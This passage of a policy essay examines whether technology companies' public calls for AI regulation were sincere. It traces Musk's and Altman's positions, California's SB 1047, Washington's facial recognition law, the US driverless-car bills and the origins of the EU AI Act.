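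Their calls look more like what economists call cheap talk, a statement that requires the speaker to give up almost nothing and commits them to nothing. Cheap talk can be sincere, but listeners have little reason to believe it because an insincere speaker could say the same thing.

Companies' support for regulation is more convincing when it requires some risk or sacrifice. Companies that offer draft text commit themselves to details they could otherwise object to later, and those that testify let legislators ask them awkward questions. Spending money to get a bill passed shows that they care about it. The best evidence of support is backing a rule that limits their own business.

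| Test | Musk, 2014–20 | Altman, 2014–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft text | None known | A five-part outline in 2015, with no legal text |
| Testimony | A speech to governors, but no known testimony on an AI bill | None known, though OpenAI's Greg Brockman testified about AI in 2016 |
| Money | $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, but no known lobbying for a law | No known lobbying for a law |
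| Costs accepted | Said rules should cover Tesla, but backed no bill that would have done so | Proposed rules that would have covered OpenAI, but backed no bill |

Musk took the danger seriously enough to spend $10 million on research. Hiring a few lawyers and lobbyists to work on a bill would have cost much less.

A company can support an AI bill because it would hurt smaller competitors or because it would hold careless rivals to the same safety standard. Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would lose 0.05% of it, while a startup with $10 million would lose half. The large company could therefore benefit from the rule despite the cost. Jang, in *We can't regulate AI*, warns readers to be very suspicious when companies try to shape regulation, but also points out that a legal minimum lets a responsible company spend on safety without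 careless rivals undercutting it.

### Altman's licence and California's SB 1047

Altman did better on these tests in 2023. That May, he proposed a specific measure to the Senate, a federal licence that OpenAI itself would have needed. Stigler might have replied that a leading company would ask for exactly such a licence. OpenAI was also lobbying privately to soften the EU's AI Act. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

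SB 1047, a bill introduced in 2024 by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, tested the industry's position. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could have sued developers. The bill was less demanding than Altman's proposal in that it did not require a licence.

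OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it anyway. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks, which was consistent with Altman's testimony about a federal agency. But no federal bill was close to passing, and Wiener told Lovely that companies had used the same argument against his net neutrality bill while making it impossible for Congress to act.

Anthropic offered in a letter to support California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, if its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, changed it. The company wanted the state to punish developers mainly after a disaster and otherwise let them design their own safety plans. Wiener's amendments in August 2024 gave Anthropic most of this. They also removed a proposed new agency and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Anthropic did not get everything it wanted, since the bill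 still required audits and checks on customers of large computing centres. The company then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it.

Musk finally gave public support to a specific bill, SB 1047, even though it would have imposed duties on his own AI company, xAI. The bill would also have applied to OpenAI, which he was suing, so he had more than one reason to support it.

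The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had asked him to veto it. Lovely, who strongly favoured the bill, points out that many of them had taken large donations from technology interests. Some researchers and open-source developers had also opposed the bill. Newsom said he vetoed it because it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something risky. IBM had been making a similar argument for years.

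The veto is good evidence for the industry influence explanation, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because nobody can show that Newsom would have signed the bill without the lobbying. It also shows why influence depends on institutions. The opponents had lost in both chambers but needed only the governor to reject the bill, and the legislature had not overridden a veto since 1979.

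### The turn towards light regulation

OpenAI's position had changed by 2025. In March it asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws and offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government. In May, Altman, who had proposed licensing two years earlier, told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

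The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong, cheap model that January, which made the race with China look much closer and may have given Altman a good reason to change his mind. But he had already rejected the argument about foreign competition in 2015. His company also had good reason to agree with the new president, who disliked AI regulation, because it wanted his help with data centres and chips.

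Industry figures then began spending heavily on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes strict state AI laws and supports a light national framework. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Attack advertisements against one sponsor can also deter other legislators from sponsoring similar bills. Carpenter and Moss list the threat of political retaliation among the ways an industry can capture officials who would prefer to serve the public.

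Brockman gave his own money, so his donations are weaker evidence of what OpenAI wanted. Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53, California's milder replacement for SB 1047.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. The charge is plausible in principle, since Anthropic markets itself as the careful company and might gain from rules that match its existing practices. But California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies, which makes it a poor way to keep startups out. By supporting the bill, Anthropic also lost the goodwill of an administration that was a large potential customer.

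### The shelved federal order

Even a voluntary measure stalled in 2026. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a blog post, describes a presidential order that would have let the government, with companies' consent, review the most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. The White House invited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it the next morning. According to the post, Zuckerberg and Musk had each spoken to Trump in the meantime, and Sacks had told officials the order was unnecessary. OpenAI supported the order. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

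If this account is right, Musk helped to stop a much weaker version of the oversight he had asked the governors for in 2017. The post does not include his side of the conversation, and he may have objected to the details. The account also shows that the industry was divided. OpenAI supported the order, which imposed no duties, but could not save it, so a company can sincerely back a measure and still lose to other companies.

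The post also reports that in May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both backed an Illinois bill requiring outside audits, a type of rule OpenAI had not endorsed before. They were supporting a binding law that would add to their own costs. But the auditors would check whether a company followed its own safety framework, not whether its models were safe, so a company could pass even if its framework left out a known danger.

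## Facial recognition and driverless cars, where companies backed actual bills

Facial recognition and driverless cars are much easier to define in a statute than AI in general, and companies backed specific bills on both. In 2020, Washington State passed a facial recognition law fairly close to what Microsoft wanted. Carmakers and technology companies wanted a federal law on driverless cars. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2017, but it died in the Senate.

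### What Microsoft asked for

Facial recognition software measures a face in a picture, turns the measurements into a numerical code and compares that code with others. A phone only has to compare a face with one stored code, its owner's. Police often compare an unknown face with a large gallery of stored faces, which gives the software many more chances to pick the wrong person.

Microsoft was already selling facial recognition software when it first asked for regulation in July 2018. The month before, people had criticised the company online over a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), because a Microsoft marketing post had suggested that the agency might use facial recognition. The company said the contract covered email and similar services. In *Facial recognition technology*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that elected governments should regulate companies,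 because the alternative was for unelected companies to regulate the government.

Smith asked Congress to set up a bipartisan commission of experts and listed eight questions for lawmakers, without answering them. They included whether police software should meet a minimum standard of accuracy, whether shops should need people's consent, and what rights someone should have after a false match. At this stage, Microsoft's call was little closer to a statute than Musk's proposal for a committee, though it concerned a recognisable product.

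Five months later Microsoft answered several of the questions itself. Smith spoke at the Brookings Institution on 6 December 2018, and Microsoft's *Facial recognition* set out seven rules the company wanted governments to start adopting in 2019. The table compares the rules with two Washington State bills.

| Microsoft's proposal, December 2018 | Washington Privacy Act, 2019 (failed) | SB 6280, 2020 (enacted) |
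|---|---|---|
| Sellers explain what the software can and can't do | Included | Agencies publish this, and sellers disclose complaints of bias |
| Sellers let outsiders test it for accuracy and bias | Included | Included for software that agencies use |
| People review decisions with serious consequences | Included for companies | Included for agencies |
| Users obey laws against discrimination | Sellers' contracts had to require it | Agencies may not single people out by race, religion, politics and other traits |
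| Businesses post a clear notice | Included for premises open to the public | Not included |
| Entering after such a notice counts as consent | Included | Not included |
| Police need a court order to follow a particular person in public, except in an emergency | Included | Included, and extended to real-time identification |

The testing rule would have required sellers to offer a connection through which testers could send pictures to the software and get results back. Microsoft argued that customers can't choose the fairer product if nobody can compare them. The rule may have been a good one, but Microsoft also had a commercial reason to want comparisons, since a federal evaluation had just ranked its algorithms at or near the top of the 127 tested.

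The consent rule would have given people much less protection. Someone who needed medicine from the only pharmacy in town would have been treated as consenting by walking in. Microsoft acknowledged that European law was stricter and that consumer groups would want more, but it preferred to take one quick step and learn from experience.

### Two bills fail in 2019

Reuven Carlyle, a Democratic state senator from Seattle, included rules like Microsoft's in the Washington Privacy Act, SB 5376. The bill would also have let people see, correct and delete data that companies held about them. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Analysis 2SSB 5376* (2019), only the state attorney general could have enforced it. A company would have had 30 days to fix a violation before it faced a penalty of up to $2,500, or $7,500 for an intentional violation.

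The Senate passed the bill 46–1 in March 2019. GeekWire (2019) reports that Brad Smith expected its rules to become the global standard in practice, because Microsoft and Amazon would have to follow them.

Amazon asked Carlyle to change the testing rule, according to IAPP's *Microsoft supports Washington state facial-recognition bill*, and would not say whether it supported the bill. Smith told Insurance Journal (2019) that opposing such tests was like a car company "objecting to testing of airbags".

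A rival bill, HB 1654, would have stopped state and local agencies from using facial recognition until the attorney general reported on independent tests for bias and the state met other conditions. Microsoft opposed it as too restrictive, according to IAPP's *Microsoft opposes new Washington state facial-recognition bill*. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1654* (2019) describes how a House committee approved the bill only after replacing the moratorium with a requirement that agencies follow existing rules on biometric data. The bill did not become law.

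Carlyle's bill also failed in the House, although Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office. Government Technology's *Why Did Washington State's Privacy Legislation Collapse?* quotes Zack Hudgins, the Democrat who chaired the House technology committee, on the main disputes. Legislators disagreed about facial recognition, and Hudgins thought that loose definitions would let companies put almost anything into a user agreement. Critics also wanted individuals to be able to sue companies.

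House leaders kept the bill alive past a deadline by replacing its contents with a statement of good intentions. They invited Microsoft, Amazon, Comcast and a state business association to negotiate new text with seven legislators. No consumer or civil rights group took part. Bothell Reporter's *Data privacy, facial recognition bill dies but drama lingers* (2019) says the negotiators met five times in three days, while Hudgins sent drafts to dozens of people outside the negotiations. The House did not vote on a new version before its April deadline.

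The companies had excellent access to the drafting but still didn't get a law. The closed meetings may even have hurt the bill, because they gave the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group that opposed it, good evidence that companies were writing their own rules.

### Washington's 2020 law

Joe Nguyen, a Democratic Washington state senator who was also a program manager at Microsoft, introduced SB 6280 in January 2020. Many of the state's part-time legislators have other jobs. *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State* describes a hearing at which a Microsoft lobbyist, Ryan Harkins, praised the bill to a panel that included Nguyen. Apart from Nguyen, Microsoft was the only witness in favour at that hearing and before the House technology committee.

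The House made the bill much tougher. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020), the House version covered private companies as well as government. An elected council or similar body would have had to approve an agency's plans, and people harmed by violations could have sued. Companies would have owed at least $7,500 per violation. A shop that scanned 1,000 customers without their consent would have owed at least $7.5 million if a court counted each customer as a separate violation.

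The Senate rejected these changes, and negotiators from both chambers dropped the coverage of private companies, the approval requirement and the right to sue. The compromise passed 53–43 in the House and 27–21 in the Senate on 12 March, the last day of the session. Representative Debra Entenman, who had sponsored a three-year moratorium, called it "a sensible compromise", according to Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*.

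The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020) defines facial recognition in one sentence and excludes uses such as unlocking a phone. A state or local agency that wants the technology must first publish a report on its purpose, its handling of data and its rate of false matches. If independent tests find an error rate above 1%, the report must explain what the agency will do about it. The agency must also hold at least three community meetings and publish the final report 90 days before it starts using the software. At a false-match rate of 1%, police who compared 50,000 faces with a watch list would get 500 false alerts.

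Companies that supply agencies must allow independent tests. If a test finds a material and unfair difference in performance between groups, the company has 90 days to develop and implement a plan to reduce it. The Security Industry Association, which represents makers of security products, opposed the bill at the House hearing. One objection at the hearing was that the testing rule would put small developers at a disadvantage, because most did not offer their software publicly. Microsoft already sold its software as an online service, so the rule would probably have been easier for it to meet.

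Police need a warrant to use facial recognition to follow someone's movements over time, identify people in real time or persistently track a person they haven't identified. The exceptions are emergencies and court orders to find missing people or identify the dead. A match alone can't establish probable cause, the standard of evidence police need for an arrest or search. Agencies must tell criminal defendants before trial if they used facial recognition on them.

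SB 6280 imposes duties on government users, the second row of the scale. It took effect in July 2021, but agencies with existing contracts did not have to publish a report until renewal.

Governor Jay Inslee signed the bill on 31 March 2020 but vetoed a 21-member task force, saying the legislature had not funded it. Eight of the seats would have gone to groups representing communities with a history of being surveilled, and two to facial recognition companies. In *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, Microsoft welcomed the law as a "significant breakthrough", thanked Nguyen and disclosed that he worked for the company.

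The ACLU of Washington had wanted a moratorium so that the communities most affected could decide whether agencies should use facial recognition at all. It objected that agencies would face no consequences if they ignored the law, and that most uses needed no warrant. It also objected that an agency could use the technology to deny someone housing, health care or food as long as a person reviewed the decision. It argued that this review would be a weak safeguard because people tend to defer to computers.

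The criticism about enforcement is strong, because the final text has no penalty and the House had already written a right to sue that would have helped. The complaint about essential services is more debatable. The law doesn't require agencies to use facial recognition for such decisions, but it does allow for the possibility that they might. The state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs also opposed the bill, for what Biometric Update calls "essentially opposite reasons".

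### City bans, sales halts and Congress

Cities were moving faster and going further. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, and Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed within about two months. At least seven US cities had blocked government use by the time Inslee signed SB 6280, according to ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft*, and the ACLU of Northern California later counted 20. In 2020, Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public. Cities could act quickly because a council has clear authority over its own police and needs consent from few others.

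SB 6280 did not stop local governments from adopting stricter rules. In 2021 King County, which includes Seattle and Microsoft's headquarters, banned its own agencies from using facial recognition. By contrast, the failed Washington Privacy Act (Washington State Legislature, *Substitute Senate Bill 5376*) would have overridden local rules on companies' use of personal data, so a Washington city probably could not have copied Portland's ban on facial recognition by businesses.

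Amazon preferred a national law. In February 2019 it published five guidelines in AWS's *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation*. It wanted users to obey existing civil rights law, police to check matches themselves and report on their use of the software, and businesses to post notices. It also recommended that police accept only matches with a confidence score of at least 99%. The score is the software's estimate of how well two faces match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

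The threshold mattered to Amazon because the ACLU had tested its software in 2018 and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon said the ACLU had used the wrong threshold. The guidelines mostly put duties on Amazon's customers, and the company offered support for standard tests but didn't propose a legal requirement that sellers open their software to outsiders. In September 2019 its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, said the company was drafting its own federal legislation, but it doesn't seem to have published a draft.

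After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, protests put police technology under much more scrutiny. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. On 10 June Amazon stopped police from using its software for a year, saying this might give Congress time to act. It extended the halt indefinitely in 2021. On 11 June Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

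Microsoft also said it had no such customers at the time, so its promise cost it little immediate revenue, while Amazon gave up existing police business. But the halts were voluntary and did not cover specialist companies such as Clearview AI, which kept selling to police.

In 2019 Elijah Cummings and Jim Jordan, the leading Democrat and Republican on the House Oversight Committee, both wanted limits on government use of facial recognition. Senators from both parties introduced two bills. One, which Microsoft endorsed, would have required companies to get consent before using the technology on customers. The other would have required federal agents to get a court order before using it for prolonged tracking. In June 2020 several Democrats proposed a third bill, a moratorium on federal use. None of the three became law.

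Bills failed partly because supporters of regulation disagreed about whether to limit the technology or ban it. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 35 want a ban, 40 want moderate rules and 25 want no law. If those who want a ban vote against moderate rules because they think the rules would only legitimise the technology, the rules fail 60–40. The ban fails 65–35, so no law passes even though 75 members want one. Entenman helped to break this kind of deadlock in Washington State by accepting less than a moratorium.

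Other states made no progress. Three times in five years, most recently in 2024, California rejected bills that would have permitted government use of facial recognition, according to the ACLU of Northern California. Microsoft had supported the first bill in 2020.

Congress still had not passed a general law on facial recognition by 2026. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission used its existing powers to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using the technology for five years, after the chain's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In February 2026 Democrats proposed banning immigration agencies from using it, after ICE agents began scanning people's faces with a phone app, but the proposal had little chance because Republicans controlled both chambers. ICE's possible use of facial recognition had helped prompt Microsoft's first call for a law nearly eight years earlier.

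### The driverless-car bargain

NHTSA regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, but the software in a driverless car is both part of the vehicle and its driver, so the division of authority is unclear. By 2017 about 20 states had passed laws on driverless cars, and companies worried that they would have to build different versions for different states.

The SELF DRIVE Act in the House and the AV START Act in the Senate, both introduced in 2017, would have freed companies from state rules on the design, construction or performance of driverless cars, while leaving states in charge of matters such as registration and insurance. They would also have let companies sell many more cars that didn't meet existing federal standards. Some of those standards assume a human driver, so a car with no steering wheel or pedals can fail them even if it is safe.

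NHTSA could already exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer from its safety standards. The House bill would have raised the limit to 25,000 in the first year and 100,000 by the third. The Senate bill would have raised it to 15,000, and then to 80,000 by the third year. Companies would still have had to show that an exempt car was at least as safe as one that met the standards.

In return, companies would have had to give NHTSA information on the safety of their systems and write plans for protecting them from hackers. The House bill gave NHTSA two years to finish its rule on these safety assessments, which was optimistic for an agency bound by the usual rulemaking process. The ban on state rules would have started much sooner, so for at least a few years states would have had no power over the design of driverless cars and there would have been no federal standard for their software.

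Supporters included General Motors, Ford, Google's sister company Waymo, Uber and Lyft. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its bill 54–0, and the full House passed it by voice vote on 6 September 2017, less than two months after Musk spoke to the governors. The Senate Commerce Committee approved AV START that October. Both bills left out heavy trucks, as the Teamsters union had wanted, which removed one powerful opponent.

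### The Senate and the death in Arizona

John Thune, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, hoped to pass AV START by unanimous consent, which avoids days of debate but lets a single senator block the bill. Several Democrats objected. Five of them, including Dianne Feinstein, Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey, wrote in a letter on 14 March 2018 that they were concerned the bill would put unproven cars on the road without enough federal oversight and leave states unable to protect people.

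They also wanted to stop companies from using forced arbitration, in which customers agree in advance to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A passenger could lose the right to sue by accepting the terms in a taxi app, while a pedestrian hit by the same car could still sue, having signed nothing. Trial lawyers, who make their living from such cases and donate heavily to Democrats, pressed for the change. The companies had a financial interest too, and lawsuits would have been one of the few checks left if the bill had passed before NHTSA wrote its standards.

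Four days after the letter, on 18 March, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. Uber had also set the car's original emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety operator, who was supposed to take over, had been watching a television show on her phone.

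Some senators already had doubts before the crash, and it made them harder to persuade. It did not lead Congress to pass a stricter law. Instead, a visible death seems to have helped block a bill that would have loosened some rules, which is not the effect Musk described to the governors. Thune and his allies kept negotiating, and in December 2018 they tried to attach a revised bill to year-end spending legislation. They failed, and both bills expired with that Congress.

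Arizona acted much faster. Governor Doug Ducey, who had challenged Musk at the governors' meeting, had welcomed Uber's cars to the state in 2016. He had the authority to suspend Uber's testing there without anyone else's vote, and he did so eight days after Herzberg's death.

### What filled the gap

NHTSA's guidance of September 2017 invited companies to publish a safety self-assessment covering 12 subjects, including how a car detects objects and what it does when something fails. Many companies did not publish one. After investigating Herzberg's death, the safety board urged NHTSA in 2019 to require the assessments and to evaluate them. NHTSA did not do so, but in 2021 it used its existing powers to order companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

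States made most of the other binding rules. California requires permits for driverless cars, and in October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had already hit. Arizona was more permissive, and Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public there in 2020. Waymo's cars still had steering wheels, so it did not need the exemptions that companies had asked Congress for.

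Members of Congress have tried to revive the bargain several times. In February 2026, more than eight years after the first House vote, a House subcommittee narrowly approved a new SELF DRIVE Act. The bill would raise the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles a year, require companies to prepare a documented argument that their cars are safe, and override state rules on how the cars perform.

### Who could say no

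The failure of the driverless-car bill suggests that companies could not usually get the laws they wanted. The companies agreed on its main terms, and nobody on the House committee voted against it. It failed because a few senators could delay it and two organised groups, trial lawyers and safety campaigners, gave them reasons to. On facial recognition, Microsoft won in Washington State in 2020 after losing there in 2019, but it lost in California and in Congress.

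The rules of the two legislatures probably made a difference. SB 6280 passed the Washington State Senate with the votes of 27 of its 49 members, or 55%. In the US Senate, a bill with the same share of support could not have overcome a filibuster, which takes 60 of 100 votes to end.

The final version of SB 6280 also gave other businesses little reason to fight it, because its duties fell on public agencies and their suppliers. More groups had reason to oppose the driverless-car bills, which would have taken power from states and might have left some injured people with fewer ways to get compensation. Driverless-car companies also didn't need a federal law to test and sell rides in states that allowed it, which may have made them less willing to give up arbitration.

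Microsoft clearly influenced SB 6280, and Nguyen's job and the company's isolated support at the hearings make the law look like a case of capture. But Carpenter and Moss would also ask whether policy moved away from the public interest, and the law gave agencies more duties than they had before. The ACLU could reply that the real alternative was a moratorium, but that seems unlikely because a House committee had removed the moratorium from HB 1654 a year earlier and the Senate was more cautious than the House.

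A bill that failed the same week is better evidence of industry power. Carlyle had introduced SB 6281, a privacy act that would have had extensive effects on businesses in the state, according to *Recapping Washington State's Privacy and Facial Recognition Bills* (Pozza and Garriott, 2020). The House wanted people to be able to sue under it. In *Tech Companies Block Washington State Privacy Law* (2020), EPIC, a privacy group that had backed the stronger version, blames the bill's defeat on last-minute lobbying by large technology companies. If EPIC is right, the industry blocked rules for businesses in the same week that the legislature passed Microsoft's preferred rules for government.

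## Why the European Union passed a general AI law

The European Union already had a strict general privacy law when Washington State failed to pass one in 2019 and 2020. In 2024 it added the AI Act, which puts duties on companies and public bodies across most of the economy. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations. Google, IBM and Microsoft asked for regulation in Europe much as they did in the United States. But EU politicians had started work on AI law before most of those requests, and they faced fewer of the obstacles that stopped American bills.

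### The rule on automated decisions

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect them, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. A company may still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract, if a law allows it or if the person explicitly agrees. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to review the result. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

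The word "alone" leaves a gap, because the right does not apply if an employee really considers each case. In 2023 the EU's highest court narrowed the gap by ruling that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on its score.

Industry calls cannot have prompted Article 22 of the GDPR, because the Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, almost three years before Musk spoke at MIT, and EU law had contained a similar rule since 1995. When Microsoft's July 2018 appeal for facial recognition rules appeared on a Commission web forum, one of the company's lobbyists agreed in the comments that EU data protection law already offered some protection. Congress had no such data protection law to build on.

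### Parliament asks and the Commission waits

In February 2017, five months before Musk addressed the governors, the European Parliament passed *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution asking the Commission to propose legislation on legal questions that robots and AI might raise over the next 10 to 15 years. Members wanted common definitions, a register of some advanced robots and perhaps an EU agency for robotics and AI.

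Parliament also had trouble defining what to regulate. Its list of a smart robot's characteristics included at least some physical form, so software that ranks job applicants would not have counted. Members wanted to begin with civil liability, meaning who pays when a robot hurts someone, but the EU still has no liability law specific to AI. The Commission proposed one in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, although a separate 2024 law made clear that ordinary product liability covers software.

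The Commission was free to refuse Parliament's request. In its AI strategy of April 2018 it offered investment and ethics guidelines, and it did not propose a general AI law until 2021. Parliament could not propose a law itself, so the Commission's control over proposals held back regulation at first.

### The dispute over red lines

The Commission appointed a group of 52 experts to write the guidelines. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 26 came from companies or their lobbying associations, and only four were experts in ethics.

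Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who accused companies of ethics washing, was a member. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, drew up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. These uses included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, identifying people automatically by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Metzinger says industry members then pushed to remove the term "red lines". The final guidelines of April 2019 contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable".

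Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC particularly blamed Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who ran DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members included Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl would not comment to Klöver and Fanta, but in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) she called the result a breakthrough by a very diverse group. In *AI at the service of society*, his slides for a March 2019 event at Parliament, Metzinger (2019) complained that industry dominated the guidelines. But a month later he called them the best in the world on the subject, in an article quoted in Business and Human Rights Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*.

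The group also cut a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of people, but this time the pressure came from two academics rather than from industry. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave if the section stayed, and the group moved the danger closest to Musk's and Altman's warnings to a footnote. Floridi had recently been willing to advise Google, but many researchers with no such connection also found these long-term risks unrealistic.

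The EU's AI Act later adopted, at least in part, three of the four red lines above that the companies had defeated. It bans social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act omits the fourth, on weapons, because it doesn't cover military uses.

### A candidate's promise

Ursula von der Leyen committed the Commission to AI legislation in July 2019, when she needed Parliament's approval to become Commission president. She promised to propose a law within 100 days of taking office and to answer Parliament's formal requests with legislative proposals. She won by only nine votes more than she needed, so members had unusual leverage over her. Pichai's newspaper article calling for regulation appeared six months later, so it can't have been the reason for her promise.

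She met the deadline with a set of options rather than a draft law. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed that a system should normally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky. Health care would be a risky sector, but a fault in a hospital's appointment software would not usually do enough damage to justify new rules. Hiring software and remote facial recognition would always count as high-risk. Two ethicists from the expert group complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*.

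In October 2020 Parliament increased the pressure by sending the Commission the full text of a draft regulation. The Commission published its own bill, the *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, in April 2021. The proposal cites Parliament's request, von der Leyen's promise and a public consultation in which most participants supported some regulation.

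### Product safety as a template

The EU had no AI regulator either, but it had a standard way of regulating products such as toys and lifts. A law sets general safety requirements, and private standards bodies turn them into technical specifications. A manufacturer that follows the specifications can presume that its product complies. The manufacturer checks the product, or pays an independent body to check it where the law requires, and then puts a CE mark on it. National authorities can inspect products on sale and order dangerous ones off the market.

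The Commission applied the same method to risky AI. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to assess the software's risks, use suitable data, keep records, test the software's accuracy and make sure a person can oversee it. For most uses of this kind, the company checks its own compliance. It can then sell the software in every member state.

This meant the Commission did not have to design a licensing agency like the one Andrew Tutt proposed for the United States. But the method suits some AI badly because, while a laboratory can measure the lead in a toy, experts disagree about how to measure the fairness of hiring software.

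The single market also gave the European Commission a reason to act early. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to replace differing national rules with common ones so that goods and services can cross borders. The Commission warned in 2020 that national AI rules were starting to diverge, though its examples were rather weak because none was a binding AI law. A German commission had recommended five levels of regulation, Denmark had a prototype of a data ethics seal, and Malta ran a voluntary certification scheme.

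Companies in the United States also complained about a patchwork of state laws. But unlike the moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025, the AI Act imposes common duties where it displaces national rules.

### Regulating AI by its use

The AI Act defines AI broadly, but the legal duties for a system depend mostly on what people use it for. A shop can forecast ice-cream sales with almost no new duties, while an employer who uses similar mathematics to rank job applicants is using a high-risk system. The table shows the main categories and when their rules apply, after the EU's 2026 changes.

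| Category | Example | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring | Do not sell or use | February 2025; December 2026 for apps that make fake nudes of real people |
| General-purpose models | The model behind a chatbot | Document the model; for the most powerful, also test for and reduce serious risks | August 2025 |
| Systems that could deceive | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that AI is involved | August 2026 |
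| High-risk uses | Ranking job applicants | Risk assessment, records, accuracy, human oversight | December 2027, originally August 2026 |
| High-risk products | AI that controls a lift's safety function | The same, checked along with the product | August 2028, originally August 2027 |
| Everything else | Sales forecasts | Almost none | – |

Classifying AI by use worked much less well for a model with no single purpose. The same model can write a poem or screen a job application, and its developer may not know how each customer will use it. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models.

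### What Google and OpenAI wanted

OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, according to a document *Time* published in 2023. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply a model to a risky task. Under that approach, a small firm that built a hospital tool on Google's model would have to show that the tool was safe, although only Google would know how it had trained the model. Google could reply that only the small firm knew how hospitals would use the tool.

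In May 2023, eight days after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He took the threat back two days later. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* accuses technology companies of asking for regulation in public while fiercely resisting rules for AI models in private.

The companies had access to members of Parliament and Commission officials. Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* cites at least 565 meetings about the Act between members of Parliament and business interests. Social Europe reports that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in most of 2023 were with industry. Neither figure measures what the companies gained from the meetings. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by the campaign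 group Corporate Europe Observatory, credits the companies' lobbying with narrowing the definition of AI and delaying a decision on general-purpose models.

ChatGPT made that decision harder to postpone. OpenAI released it six days before national governments agreed their position on the Act in December 2022. Parliament adopted its position the following June, according to European Sources Online, and wanted binding requirements for the models behind such products.

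The most serious resistance came from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding duties on general-purpose models. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, well above the 35% needed to block a law in the Council, but a blocking group must also include at least four countries. The three governments eventually accepted a compromise that put duties on all developers of general-purpose models and used a compute threshold to help identify the most powerful models.

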